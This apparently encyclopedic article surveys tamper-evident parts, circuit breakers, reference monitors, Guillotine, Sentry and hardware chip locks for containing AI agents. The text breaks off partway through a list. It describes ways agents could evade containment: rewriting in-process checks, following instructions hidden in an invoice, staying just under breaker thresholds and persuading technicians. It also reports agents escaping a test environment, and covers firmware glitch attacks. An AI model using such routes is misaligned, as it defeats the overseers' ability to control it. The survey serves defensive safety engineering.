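# Tamper-evident components and circuit breakers for containing autonomous AI systems

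## What tamper-evident components and circuit breakers are

A tamper-evident component is a part of a machine or program built so that any alteration leaves a sign an inspector can find. A circuit breaker automatically limits or stops a system when some measurement reaches a set level, and raises an alarm. Banks and power grids have relied on such devices for decades. Writers on AI safety propose using them to contain autonomous AI systems, or agents, which are programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little human involvement and have direct access to tools such as files, web browsers and payment accounts.

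An electricity meter's seal and a household fuse show the difference. The seal is a loop of wire closed with a crimped tag. It is too weak to keep anyone out, but a householder who opens the case to slow the count has to break the loop, and the next meter reader sees the break. A fuse is a thin strip of metal that carries the household's current and melts when the current rises too high, whatever the cause. This opens the circuit before the wires in the wall get hot enough to start a fire, and nobody has to notice or decide anything.

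A tamper-evident component helps protect an AI system's rules by revealing changes to them, and a circuit breaker limits the damage when the rules fail. Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers up to $500 a day and keeps that limit in a settings file. If the file is tamper-evident, a change from 500 to 5,000 will show, whether an employee or the agent made it. A circuit breaker might freeze the payment account after twenty transfers in a minute, whatever the file contains. Either safeguard is weak alone, because tamper evidence doesn't prevent changes and a breaker offers little protection if the agent can quietly raise its trip point, the level at which the breaker acts. The company also has to choose that level well, since a breaker can act when there is no danger (a false trip) or fail to act when there is (a missed trip).

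### Evident, resistant, responding

"Tamper-proof" is a popular word in marketing, but engineers treat it as an aspiration, as Smith notes in *Tamper Evidence* (2011), and speak of more modest properties. Weingart (2000), in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, explains these by comparison with familiar things. A tamper-resistant device is like a bank vault, where thick steel or some other obstacle makes alteration slow and difficult. Cash machines are the usual example, though thieves have towed whole machines away with chains and four-wheel-drive vehicles. If a device is only tamper-resistant, its owner may also never learn of a break-in if the intruder tidies up afterwards.

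A tamper-responding device detects an intrusion and responds to it. In unattended equipment, the response is often to erase the secret data. Entrust's manual *Physical Security* describes a commercial example, a box that performs cryptographic work for other computers. If someone tampers with the case, the box stops that work, alerts the operator and forces a reset to factory settings. Vibration or replacing a fan does not trigger this response.

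A tamper-evident device leaves evidence of an intrusion but does not block it or respond to it. Weingart's examples include white paint that bleeds red when scratched and brittle covers that break when removed. The evidence is useful only if someone inspects the device, and Smith adds that simple seals are often easy to defeat. For these reasons, Weingart recommends combining layers. For example, if a steel case takes several days to cut through and has a tamper-evident coating, a daily check can reveal the attempt before it succeeds.

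Tampering with AI systems has to be caught sooner. A meter reader who visits every few months comes soon enough to deal with stolen electricity, but an AI agent can move money in seconds. The inspector therefore usually has to be another program that checks before each action and blocks the action if something has changed. This makes the safeguard tamper-responding as well as tamper-evident.

### Hashes, signatures and nonces

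Editing a file leaves no visible mark, so software needs another way to reveal tampering. The basic one is a hash, a short fingerprint of data that changes unpredictably if any part of the data changes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns an input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. An inspector who recorded the hash of the settings file last week can compute it again today and compare the two. The recorded hash has to be stored where the agent cannot write, because an agent that can edit both the file and the record could replace the old hash with the new one.

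A digital signature removes some of that difficulty. The signer keeps a secret number, called the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Signing software combines the private key with the hash of a message to produce a code, and anyone with the public key can check that the code fits that message and that key. In the payment example, a manager signs the line "daily limit: 500", and the payment program rejects any limit without a valid signature. The agent may be able to read the line or write a different one, but it cannot sign the new line as long as the private key stays secret and the mathematics behind the scheme remains sound.

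A signature does not expire on its own. If the manager signs "the agent may continue for 24 hours" on Monday, the agent could present the same message on Tuesday and the signature would still be valid. A nonce, a number used only once, prevents this reuse. Each morning the payment program generates a new random number and sends it to the manager, who signs the permission together with that number. The program accepts only a permission that contains the current number, so on Tuesday it rejects Monday's permission.

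An engineer can combine these parts into a logic chain. The term has no settled meaning in the literature. Here it means a series of components or checks, each of which verifies the one before it, so that a change to one link stops or exposes the rest. The payment program checks the signature on the settings file. A second program checks the hash of the payment program and signs each transfer only if the hash is right. The bank accepts only transfers that carry the second program's signature. An agent that edits the limit has to defeat the payment program, then the second program, and finally the bank, which is out of its reach.

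### Circuit breakers, kill switches and dead man's switches

The mechanisms people call kill switches respond to different signals and therefore fail in different ways, so it is better to distinguish them. Many people use the term for anything that halts an AI system. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), a study of ways to halt hostile AI agents from outside, applies it to emergency-stop buttons, dead man's controls and the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor.

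A kill switch, in the narrower sense, is a control that a person or authority uses to order a system to stop. The simplest case is the red button beside an escalator, and *The Law of Stop* (2026), by the legal scholar Perez, shows that even this can go wrong in two ways. One is that nobody presses the button when it is needed. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. The other is that anyone can press the button without cause, and the jolt can injure the people on the steps.

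People decide in advance what will trip a circuit breaker. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes breakers as pre-positioned, automatic and quick to reset. His examples are the rules that halt stock trading in a steep fall, the relays that disconnect parts of a power grid when its frequency drifts, and the systems that shut down a reactor when its readings leave the safe range. In each case, events move too fast, or the parts depend on each other too tightly, for a person to step in. The breaker separates the parts, and people then investigate and restore service.

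A dead man's switch stops a system unless permission to continue keeps arriving. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021), a catalogue of ways to confine an AI system, includes a power cut-off that operates if humans have not given confirmation within, say, the past hour. If somebody cuts the line between the operator and the machine, a dead man's switch stops the machine, but a kill switch does not because the order to stop never arrives. A circuit breaker still works as long as its sensor and cut-off are both on the machine's side of the break. The drawback of a dead man's switch is that it trips falsely whenever the network fails or the operator falls asleep.

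Gruetzemacher wants breakers to fail the same way, with disconnection as the default if someone compromises the breaker itself. That seems right for most software but is less clear for machinery. As Perez points out, an abrupt stop in a chemical plant can cause the release it was supposed to prevent. Engineers therefore speak of a safe state, the condition in which a stopped system does the least harm, which need not be "off".

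Some of the "kill switches" now in the news are circuit breakers by these definitions. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked another company's systems, OpenAI set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Automation is attractive partly because strong AI systems run across many computers at once, so a person can't stop them by switching off one machine.

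### Scaffolding and layers

Two proposals, from 2013 and 2021, brought many of these pieces together for AI. In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that rational agents, whatever their goals, tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, copy themselves and seek efficiency, and that they will do harm unless their designers are very careful. But building defences against powerful AI would probably require powerful AI.

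Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, suggested developing AI in stages, much as builders construct a stone arch. A half-built arch is unstable, so builders lay the stones over a wooden form and remove it when the arch is finished. In the AI version, people first build limited systems that they can prove safe. They then use those systems to help construct more capable successors and the proofs that those successors are safe, and repeat the process with each new generation. The older system thus constrains the newer one mainly through the proof. ARIA, a British government research agency, has set out a more direct arrangement in which a "gatekeeper" AI works out the consequences of another agent's actions and keeps that agent within agreed limits.

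*We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013) describes tight constraints on the first systems on Omohundro's scaffold. They would run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, limit their own self-improvement and shut down reliably in specified conditions. They would also have a general fallback that works as a circuit breaker, though it isn't called one: they would shut themselves down if any reading from their environment went outside a narrow range.

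Omohundro acknowledged that a theorem about a computer is only as good as the model of the computer, and that a system with a motive to escape would look for places where the model is wrong. He also recalled a demonstration by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. Thompson described a altered compiler, the program that turns source code into running software, which inserted a secret entrance that appeared nowhere in the source code. Even a flawless proof about the source code would have missed it. Omohundro proposed a "hierarchy of trust" that starts with proof-checking programs short enough for people to verify directly, then uses them to check everything more complicated. This hierarchy is the closest thing in these writings to a logic chain, and it anticipates "provable contracts", in which hardware permits an action only if given proof that the action obeys set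 rules.

Turchin puts less weight on proof, since a proof can contain mistakes too, and more on the number of barriers. His model is the nuclear power station. A reactor's basic design makes a runaway reaction difficult. If one begins anyway, detectors pick up the extra neutrons and emergency rods drop into the core. A concrete building holds in most of the radioactivity if the core melts, and outside the building there are evacuation zones and iodine tablets. Turchin's four levels for AI follow the same order:

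- a design that fails safely;
- limits on the AI's capabilities, with circuit breakers to catch the moment when it turns against its owners;
- isolation from the outside world;
- last-resort measures against an AI that has already escaped.

The breakers belong to the second level and would react to signs such as a change in the AI's goals, a jump in its memory use or an attempt to read its own source code. One is a small program that checks the hash of the AI's code and turns the AI off if the hash is wrong. Turchin does not regard this check as a solution by itself, because hackers have easily broken most commercial software.

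Layering barriers reduces the chance that all of them will fail. If each of four barriers fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail together is 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand. Turchin supposes about thirty poor measures, each of which fails nine times in ten. The chance that all of them fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent.

The barriers must be independent to add much protection. If one stolen administrator password opens all four, they are worth no more than one. Turchin discusses a related objection from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that an agent capable enough to get past one stage may be able to get past them all or find a route around them. A safety device can also make matters worse. The emergency rods at Chernobyl had tips that briefly increased the reaction as they went in, and this contributed to the disaster. Turchin thinks layers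 could help to contain an AI of roughly human ability, for a limited number of uses, in a single program on a single computer. He does not expect them to hold a superintelligent system or one spread over many machines, and companies already run many systems of the second kind.

### Three adversaries

How useful these safeguards are depends on what they have to withstand. The mildest case is a malfunctioning agent that isn't trying to get around its limits but misreads an instruction, or gets stuck in a loop and pays the same invoice repeatedly. Simple measurements, such as the number of transfers per minute, tend to reveal this kind of harm, and cutting the connection stops it. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends circuit breakers for accidents and notes that they can be deployed now with fairly little political difficulty.

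Perez writes that a train resists stopping only through its momentum, whereas a capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it. If the breaker trips at twenty transfers a minute, an agent working against its limits can make nineteen. A quick reset is useful after an accident, but it lets this kind of agent behave well until someone resets the breaker and then carry on. Gruetzemacher would therefore have people keep restrictions in place against such an agent until they have verified that the threat is gone.

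The remaining adversary is a person with physical access to the hardware. Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, repeat a classification of attackers that runs from clever outsiders with modest equipment, through knowledgeable insiders, to organisations that can pay for teams of specialists and the best tools. They argue that the critical question is always whether the attacker can get unsupervised access to the device. In one of their examples, a service engineer could disable the tamper protection on a security module that banks used to protect customers' PINs, then extract the secret keys on the next visit. Banks did not consider this a problem, because they kept the modules under observation in a computer room and controlled service visits closely. The module would have been a poor safeguard in an unwatched building.

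The payment example shows how protection against one adversary can fail against another. A hash stored beside the settings file catches accidental corruption, but an agent with permission to write there can change both the file and the hash. A signature stops that agent if the private key is stored elsewhere, but not a technician who opens the machine and replaces the chip that checks signatures. A steel case with a tamper-responding lid may stop the technician, but it offers no protection against an agent that arrives over the network. An agent that cannot touch the hardware may also be able to persuade someone who can, so Turchin would give no single person the authority to let an AI out of confinement.

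## Placing the safeguard where the AI cannot change it

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it needed a way to stop one user's program from reading another user's secrets. The security consultant James Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor. This is a component that checks every attempt by a program to refer to data, a device or another program (hence the name) and then allows or refuses it. Anderson set three requirements:

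- programs cannot tamper with the monitor;
- programs cannot act without going through it;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Security engineers have mostly used such ideas to protect software from malicious users. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) points out that with AI agents, everything around the software now needs protection from it. Anderson's requirements still apply, and whether a safeguard can meet them depends largely on where it runs.

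### Inside the agent's own process

Suppose a developer writes the payment agent in Python and puts the $500 limit in a short function that runs just before the one that contacts the bank. Both functions run in the same process as the agent, so they share its memory. The agent can also run small pieces of code, which it needs to add up invoices. A supplier's invoice for $5,000 then arrives with instructions hidden in its text, and the agent follows them.

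The check meets none of the three requirements. Python lets a running program redefine its own parts, so code that the agent runs can replace the function with one that approves everything. The agent can also bypass the function, because the bank password is in the same memory and any tool with internet access can use it. And although the function may be only ten lines long, a reviewer would have to verify the whole program, because every other part of the process can change what those lines do.

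Dobrin and Chmiel cite a case from the launch of Galileo Agent Control, a product that adds checks to agents. An agent in production got past an output check in its own process by taking the same action through a different tool. Galileo still chooses to run its checks inside the agent's process because they can inspect every step of the agent's work there, not only what leaves the process, and they add almost no delay. Such checks are a reasonable first filter for an agent that makes mistakes, but a poor last defense against one that is working around its limits.

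Moving the check further from the agent makes it harder for the agent to reach, but usually makes the agent slower or more awkward to use. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) sorts containment measures by how much inconvenience developers will accept. Light containment is simple enough for people who doubt their AI is dangerous, and includes firewalls and sandboxes (restricted environments for running untrusted programs). Medium containment adds costs but keeps them within the same order of magnitude. Heavy containment is supposed to hold even a superintelligent system, for example by limiting its output to a few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order. The paper predicts that companies in a race will avoid heavy containment because anyone who used it would fall behind.

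### In a separate process

An operating system gives each process its own memory and stops other processes from accessing it. The developer can therefore move the check and the bank password into a second process and close the agent's other routes to the network. The agent sends a request, such as "pay $300 to this supplier", and the second process decides whether to make the payment. To change the check, the agent would have to exploit a flaw in the operating system or in the code that reads its requests. The drawbacks are that the agent must message another program before each action and that somebody must write down in advance what the agent may do.

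OpenShell, an open-source program from the chip maker NVIDIA, works roughly this way and denies everything its owner has not permitted. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*, agents run in sandboxes and can reach the network only through a supervisor. The supervisor can let an agent read from a service but not write to it, and OpenShell can keep real passwords out of the sandbox.

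NVIDIA tested this with agents that tried to gain write access to a protected code repository, in ten half-hour sessions and two lasting two hours. According to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, an AI reviewer made 416 decisions on permission requests and wrongly approved one request that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. This gives a little support to Anderson's third requirement, since a fixed rule caught an error that a much more complicated reviewer had made.

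### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

Dobrin and Chmiel, of the company ARYA Labs, add requirements to the separate process. They first built their "kernel", a program that authorises or refuses an agent's actions, to govern an AI system of their own that rewrites parts of itself. They require the kernel to run in its own process and sit on the only path between the agent and any action that matters. It must fail closed, treating an error or a missing reply as a refusal. For each permitted action, it must also leave a signed record that outsiders can check.

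The first two properties restate Anderson's. According to the paper, most rival products lack the second, and the agent's own software has to call the check and obey the answer. In this design, a request must pass four gates, any of which can refuse it: the web server, the application, the individual tool and the software that contacts the kernel. The agent also won't start unless it can reach the kernel, and it stops taking consequential actions if the kernel stays unreachable for too long.

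This arrangement works like a dead man's switch and has the same drawback. Anyone who can overload the kernel can halt the agent, and so can an ordinary crash. Speed is less of a problem, at least at moderate load. In a comparison test with twenty simultaneous requests, 99 per cent finished within about half a second, and on the production machine the kernel met a limit of ten milliseconds. The program slowed down at a hundred simultaneous requests, and its behaviour under sustained load has not yet been measured.

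Containment was tested on a copy of ARYA's production system. One campaign consisted of 6,240 hostile authorisation requests, most of them sent to the finished kernel over a network connection. They included forged permissions, reused permissions and attempts to act while the kill switch was on, and none succeeded. In another test, an agent built to escape tried to modify its own system 1,000 times. The kernel refused all 704 attempts on the protected core, which included the policy and the kernel itself, and allowed 296 harmless changes elsewhere. With the kill switch on, it refused 300 more changes, including 91 harmless ones.

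#### What the zeros show

The 296 permitted changes matter because a kernel that refused everything would also have had a perfect record against attacks. The refusals are stronger evidence if the attempts differed from one another. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of 704 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁷⁰⁴, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.0042. The test therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate above roughly 0.4 per cent per attempt. An agent that succeeded 0.4 per cent of the time would still almost certainly get through at least once in a thousand attempts. The same calculation for 6,240 requests gives an upper limit of about 0.05 per cent.

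The attempts were probably far from independent. The kernel applies fixed rules, so a thousand forgeries of the same kind test the signature check little better than one does. All 704 refusals also gave the same reason, which suggests that a single rule produced them. The attacks in the simplest test setting are sorted into eight classes. If each class counts as a single trial, zero successes in eight leaves an upper limit of about 31 per cent on the attack success rate. That limit assumes the eight were a random sample of possible attacks, but the researchers chose them. The tests set no limit for attacks that nobody thought of. Dobrin and Chmiel make a similar point when they describe the result as evidence about the tested classes, not a proof of completeness.

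They do offer a narrower proof. Software checked every possible input to the function that decides whether to let a request proceed after the kernel has been failing, and confirmed that the function never allows a request it should refuse. This is the kind of analysis Anderson wanted, but the function has only twelve combinations of inputs. The parts that sign permissions and evaluate policy have been tested but not proved correct. The proof also does not establish that the inputs are true. A remaining check is whether an agent could use overload to make a dead kernel look alive.

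The set-up has other limits. The same team wrote both the kernel and the attacks, and no outside team has yet tried to break a live deployment. The team did not test its assumption that the agent could not read the operator's signing key or alter the settings of the helper program that stores policy. The kernel's history is another reason for caution. When the team moved it from one programming language to another, the two versions gave identical output on all 1,000 test requests, but the first full daily comparison on the live system found nine differences that a sampled check had missed.

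### On a virtual machine's host

A virtual machine is a software imitation of a complete computer, and the real computer it runs on is its host. If the agent and its entire operating system run inside the virtual machine and the check runs on the host, taking over the operating system does not give the agent access to the check. The agent would also need to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, the program on the host that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart.

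Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of software vulnerabilities and found a critical one from the previous two years in every major virtualisation or sandboxing product they looked at. They recommend combining different types of barrier, such as a sandbox inside a virtual machine, because barriers of the same type tend to share weaknesses. They also single out graphics processors, which do most of the computing in modern AI. Their driver software is complicated and needs deep access to the hardware, which gives an attacker many places to look for flaws.

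Virtual machines are cheap and familiar, and the guidelines class them as light containment, but the rules around them can take more work. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a setup in which each employee has a virtual machine for running agents. The setup blocks outgoing connections by default and requires a person to approve every action that changes something. For a payment agent that makes forty transfers a day, the approvals would take far more time than managing the virtual machine.

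### On separate processor cores: the Guillotine design

A virtual machine and its hypervisor normally take turns on the same processor cores, the units of a chip that carry out instructions. Each leaves traces in the chip's caches, and a program can measure these traces to learn about the other. In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) consider this unacceptable for a malicious AI that might study its containment in order to escape. Their design has four layers, and the lowest is a new kind of chip.

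Some of this chip's cores run only the AI model, and others run only the hypervisor. Each group has its own memory. The wiring between them goes one way, so hypervisor cores can pause a model core, read and change its contents, wipe it or switch it off, while model cores have no wires to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor can also lock the model's memory to stop the model from adding new executable code while it runs. This is meant to prevent the model from improving itself.

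A model core cannot contact a network card, a disk or a graphics processor directly. It writes a request into a small region of memory that it shares with a hypervisor core, then sends a signal. The hypervisor core reads the request and, if it looks reasonable, operates the device and puts the result in the shared region. The chip limits how often the model can signal, so a flood of requests cannot tie up the hypervisor.

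The next layer is the hypervisor software. It can be simpler than an ordinary hypervisor because it doesn't have to divide one set of cores among several guests, and the paper calls for a formal proof that it is correct. It records the model's inputs and outputs and passes them to a misbehaviour detector, which the paper treats as a black box. It identifies itself to every computer it contacts, so that the other side knows it may be communicating with a dangerous model, and it refuses connections from other Guillotine systems in case two models try to improve each other.

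The physical layer carries out the harsher of six levels of isolation:

1. Standard: the model works normally under the hypervisor's supervision.
2. Probation: the hypervisor restricts the model's inputs or outputs, or records more of them.
3. Severed: the model loses all contact with devices but stays powered, so that people can examine it.
4. Offline: all cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables in a way that people can reverse.
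5. Decapitation: the system damages the cables, and people must replace them by hand.
6. Immolation: fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the cores and the equipment around them.

The hypervisor software can raise the level but never lower it. Seven administrators can also change the level by vote, with three votes needed to tighten it and five to relax it. The hypervisor and the administrators' console exchange regular signals, and if either stops receiving them, the system goes offline. These rules favour safety, but they also make sabotage easier because, as written, they let three corrupt or deceived administrators order the destruction of a data centre. Most operators would probably want a higher threshold for the last two levels.

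In the fourth proposed layer, governments would legally require the most dangerous models to run on such hardware, with remote checks of the chip and software (attestation) and in-person inspections.

The paper reports no prototype and no measurements, so how much the design would slow the system is unknown. The slowdown could be considerable, because every request to a graphics processor passes through a hypervisor core. This arrangement also seems to make the graphics driver part of the trusted code, and the driver would be hard to prove correct. The separate cores protect the detector from interference but don't make it better at recognising misbehaviour.

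### On a separate machine: NVIDIA Sentry

A company can get some of this separation today without designing a chip. NVIDIA announced Sentry in September 2026, after several incidents in which agents crossed security boundaries. Sentry runs on a BlueField-4, a networking device whose processors work independently of the server's main ones. NVIDIA says Sentry continuously monitors agents and, within milliseconds, "quarantines and stops" any that try to leave their software boundary.

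An agent consists of a model, which chooses the next step, and ordinary software, which carries the step out and reports back. In the architecture NVIDIA (2026) set out in October, the two run on different processors, and the BlueField-4 sits on the only path between them. If Sentry closes that path, the software can no longer get the next step from the model. Sentry decrypts the traffic, compares each request with the owner's rules and uses AI models to look for changes in behaviour. It also reads the memory of the agent's runtime environment, so it does not depend on the agent's own reports.

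An agent that controlled its whole server would still have to break into the BlueField-4, steal an administrator's access or find a flaw in the software that reads the agent's traffic before it could alter Sentry. Sentry therefore does well on Anderson's first requirement, that the safeguard be tamperproof. It only partly meets the second, that every action be checked, because it can stop what crosses the network but not a program that deletes files on its own server. It does worst on the third, that the safeguard be small enough to test completely, because nobody can test an AI classifier completely.

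Sentry's main drawback is its hardware requirement. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) notes that Sentry needs supported equipment, whereas OpenShell can run on other companies' processors. NVIDIA says that the device can enforce access rules at up to 800 gigabits a second and that Sentry lets a server run up to 20 per cent more agents. The adversarial test with 416 decisions was of OpenShell, not Sentry. At the launch, HotHardware found few details about the millisecond cut-off claim. It matters whether that time includes detection, because a quick cut-off doesn't help if Sentry takes an hour to detect a problem.

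Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents* reports that NVIDIA has also said the platform could have stopped OpenAI's agents in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. This is NVIDIA's own judgement, made after the breach, and much would have depended on the rules OpenAI wrote for the platform.

### Behind a physical disconnect

An air gap, which means having no network connection to the outside, provides the greatest separation. An agent then has to find a person or device that crosses the gap, or send messages by some unintended route. Babcock and colleagues mention changes in power consumption that somebody might later see on a graph. The agent in the payment example could not pay anyone from behind an air gap. Disconnection therefore suits laboratory tests, or can be the last step a circuit breaker takes.

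An air gap also does not stop an agent inside it from falsifying its test results, disabling the monitoring or altering the hardware so that its changes survive a restart. A laboratory therefore needs a reference monitor inside the gap as well.

### What the two sides still share

A safeguard needs input from the agent to check what it does, and the agent needs access to something outside itself to be useful. Every design here therefore has some part that both sides use, and an agent that cannot attack the safeguard directly can attack that part instead. In Guillotine, it is the shared region of memory. Sentry has to interpret traffic and memory contents that the agent may have written. The Unfireable Safety Kernel gets part of its policy from a helper program that accepts updates while the system runs.

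Designers can make these connections narrow. Guillotine limits the rate of signals, and the kernel restricts who may send a policy update, how long it may be and which characters it may contain. Such a channel can easily go wrong. In the kernel's policy format, for example, an empty list of patterns means "allow everything", so a message that looks like a deletion could remove a restriction. Emptying the list is therefore a privileged operation.

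Layers that look independent are also weaker if they share a component. All four gates rely on the same kernel, so if it began to approve everything, all four would let the action through. Dobrin and Chmiel rely on the signed record to expose this failure, but that may happen only after the money has gone. A safeguard on a separate machine has a similar weakness if both machines install updates from a server that the agent can write to. Anyone who builds such a system should list everything that the agent and the safeguard both read, write or log in to before deciding how independent they are.

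Mickens and colleagues worry that a model could persuade a maintenance technician to change the hardware on its behalf. They call for tamper-resistant and tamper-evident chips, and for people to inspect the hardware regularly for damage and unauthorized new equipment.

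## Building chips that stop working when altered

If a safeguard runs on a separate machine, someone who buys or steals a rack of AI accelerators, such as graphics processors (GPUs), can disconnect it and run whatever they like. Engineers have proposed two ways to prevent this. One is to seal the chip in a case lined with sensors, which erase the chip's keys or disable it when somebody breaks in. The other is to build a lock into circuits that the chip needs for ordinary work, so that removing the lock also ruins the chip.

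Both devices make it harder to get round a rule or a refusal of permission, but neither can tell whether an AI system is misbehaving. Aarne, Fist and Withers made an early case for such hardware in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They focused on national security, and later proposals also deal mainly with smuggled or stolen chips and treaties between states. The same lock could stop a data centre that an AI system had taken over, as long as the system could not obtain permission to continue.

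### Licences in firmware

The quickest way to lock a chip is to change its firmware, the built-in code that runs its basic functions. Many chips already have secure boot, so they run only firmware with the manufacturer's digital signature. A manufacturer could write firmware that periodically needs a new licence and slows or stops the chip without one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version from the research organisation RAND in which an expired licence cuts a GPU to 1 per cent of its performance. Intel already sells a related product, Intel On Demand, which uses licences to switch on processor features.

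Enforcing a licence in firmware needs no new silicon, but the whole chip's protection depends on a single signature check. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a common attack in which the attacker installs altered firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage just as secure boot checks the signature. On a chip without protection against such glitches, the check can wrongly pass, and the altered firmware runs without a licence. A licence could also set a maximum for the operation counters on NVIDIA's H100 chip, but these have a similar weakness because they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them.

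### Sensors around the chip

Manufacturers have sold small cryptographic processors in tamper-responding cases for decades. The case wall contains a thin conductor folded back and forth into a mesh, and a circuit continuously measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance. A drill that cuts the conductor changes the reading. Other sensors detect attacks that might leave the mesh intact, such as lasers, radiation, voltage glitches or rapid cooling. A battery keeps the sensors running when somebody unplugs the machine. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that also treats losing the battery as tampering.

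The US government standard for this equipment is FIPS 140, and level 4 is its highest rating. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with that rating, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, though researchers did break an older IBM model. The makers publish little about their defences, so outsiders can't judge them well. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current cases, but they could not estimate the cost per device. That cost matters because if each case takes a specialist team a week to open, a state can read the secrets in one chip but can't unlock the hundred thousand chips in a data centre.

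Heat is the main obstacle to using these cases for AI. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, far more than a cryptographic processor, and the heat has to leave through the case. Petrie and colleagues worked out what would happen if a 700-watt chip with an area of 820 square millimetres sat under two centimetres of copper. The temperature difference across the copper is the heat flow per unit area, times the thickness, divided by copper's conductivity:

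(700 ÷ 0.00082) × 0.02 ÷ 401 ≈ 43 °C

The chip would therefore run about 43 °C hotter than the outside of the case. A chip can work with that difference, but the difference grows in proportion to the heat per unit area. The alternatives are to blow air through metal foam while a radio sensor monitors the foam's shape, or to circulate liquid inside the case and pass its heat to a second loop outside.

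A larger case, around a whole server or rack, is easier to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around one kind of chip. However, GPUs often fail, and technicians can't open a sealed case to replace one, so the designer would have to include spares. An attacker who got through the case would reach every chip inside.

### Erasing keys or destroying the chip

The right response to a breach depends on what the case protects. If it protects confidential data, erasing the data and keys is enough, provided that nobody later puts the compromised chip back into service. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip should frequently send an "all OK" signal so that operators investigate any chip that falls silent. If the purpose is to prevent forbidden computing, the response has to disable the chip before the intruder can disable the safeguard. They describe three ways to do it:

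- Capacitors, charged during normal operation, send a surge through the chip. A manufacturer could add them to an existing design.
- Antifuses, the opposite of fuses, start out disconnected, and a high voltage connects them permanently. The designer scatters thousands or millions of them through the chip and makes its circuits depend on them. This has to happen while the chip is still on the drawing board.
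- Nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, destroys the critical parts. It complicates manufacturing and could be dangerous if the design is poor.

Permanent destruction makes false alarms expensive, because the owner loses an accelerator if a temperature sensor trips on a hot afternoon. Anyone who learned to trigger the sensors on purpose could destroy a data centre's chips, and Petrie and colleagues require a design to rule out such attacks at scale. Their 2024 version disabled the chip after any breach. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) makes disabling the chip optional and keeps erasing keys as the standard response.

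A physically unclonable function (PUF) can provide some of this protection without a battery. It turns tiny irregularities in an object, which nobody can copy exactly, into a secret key. If the irregularities are in the mesh of the case, drilling through the wall changes them, and the chip can no longer reconstruct its key. Petrie and Aarne see several limits. Reconstructing the key can take seconds, and some attacks call for a response in milliseconds. Losing the key stops the chip only if the key unlocks something the chip needs to run, such as its firmware. Even then, an attacker who got one unencrypted copy of the firmware, perhaps from a dishonest employee of the manufacturer, could load it onto every chip. While in use, the key also passes along wires inside the chip, where a probe might read it.

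### flexHEG: a guard inside the case

A case that protects only the accelerator can't enforce rules about how people use it. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, adds a second processor inside the tamper-responding case, on the only path between the accelerator and the outside world. This "guarantee processor" acts as a reference monitor, reading what goes in and out and blocking whatever the current rules forbid. The rules might cap the size of a training run, exclude certain data or require a licence.

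Petrie and Aarne distinguish promises about the past from promises about the future. If a laboratory has to prove that it did not train a forbidden model last year, a tamper-evident case is enough, because inspectors can find any broken seal and penalise the laboratory. If it has promised not to train one next year, it could break the seals openly and carry on, so the case also has to disable the chip when the seals are broken.

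The guarantee processor would slow the system somewhat. Petrie and colleagues estimate that encrypting all traffic between chips would take about 3 per cent of an H100's computing power without special circuits for the job. Ansari points out that nobody has published a measurement of the delay from sending everything through a second processor. To save time, Petrie and Aarne would put the guard in the network card that connects a server to the others, since data centres can already swap these cards for another maker's. They wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. In 2024 the designers were building a demonstration unit from ordinary parts for less than $5,000, but they did not intend it to meet the full security requirements.

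### Weaving the lock into the circuits

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a lock that does not depend on a wall. The designer spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the accelerator, and each one controls a piece of logic that the chip needs. Each block is a dead man's switch, because an order to stop would never reach a chip in a shielded building with no internet connection. It works in six steps:

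1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its piece of logic does not run.
2. The block generates a random nonce of 128 bits. The chip's owner collects the nonces from all the blocks and sends them to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs each nonce with its private key. The signed nonce is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit.
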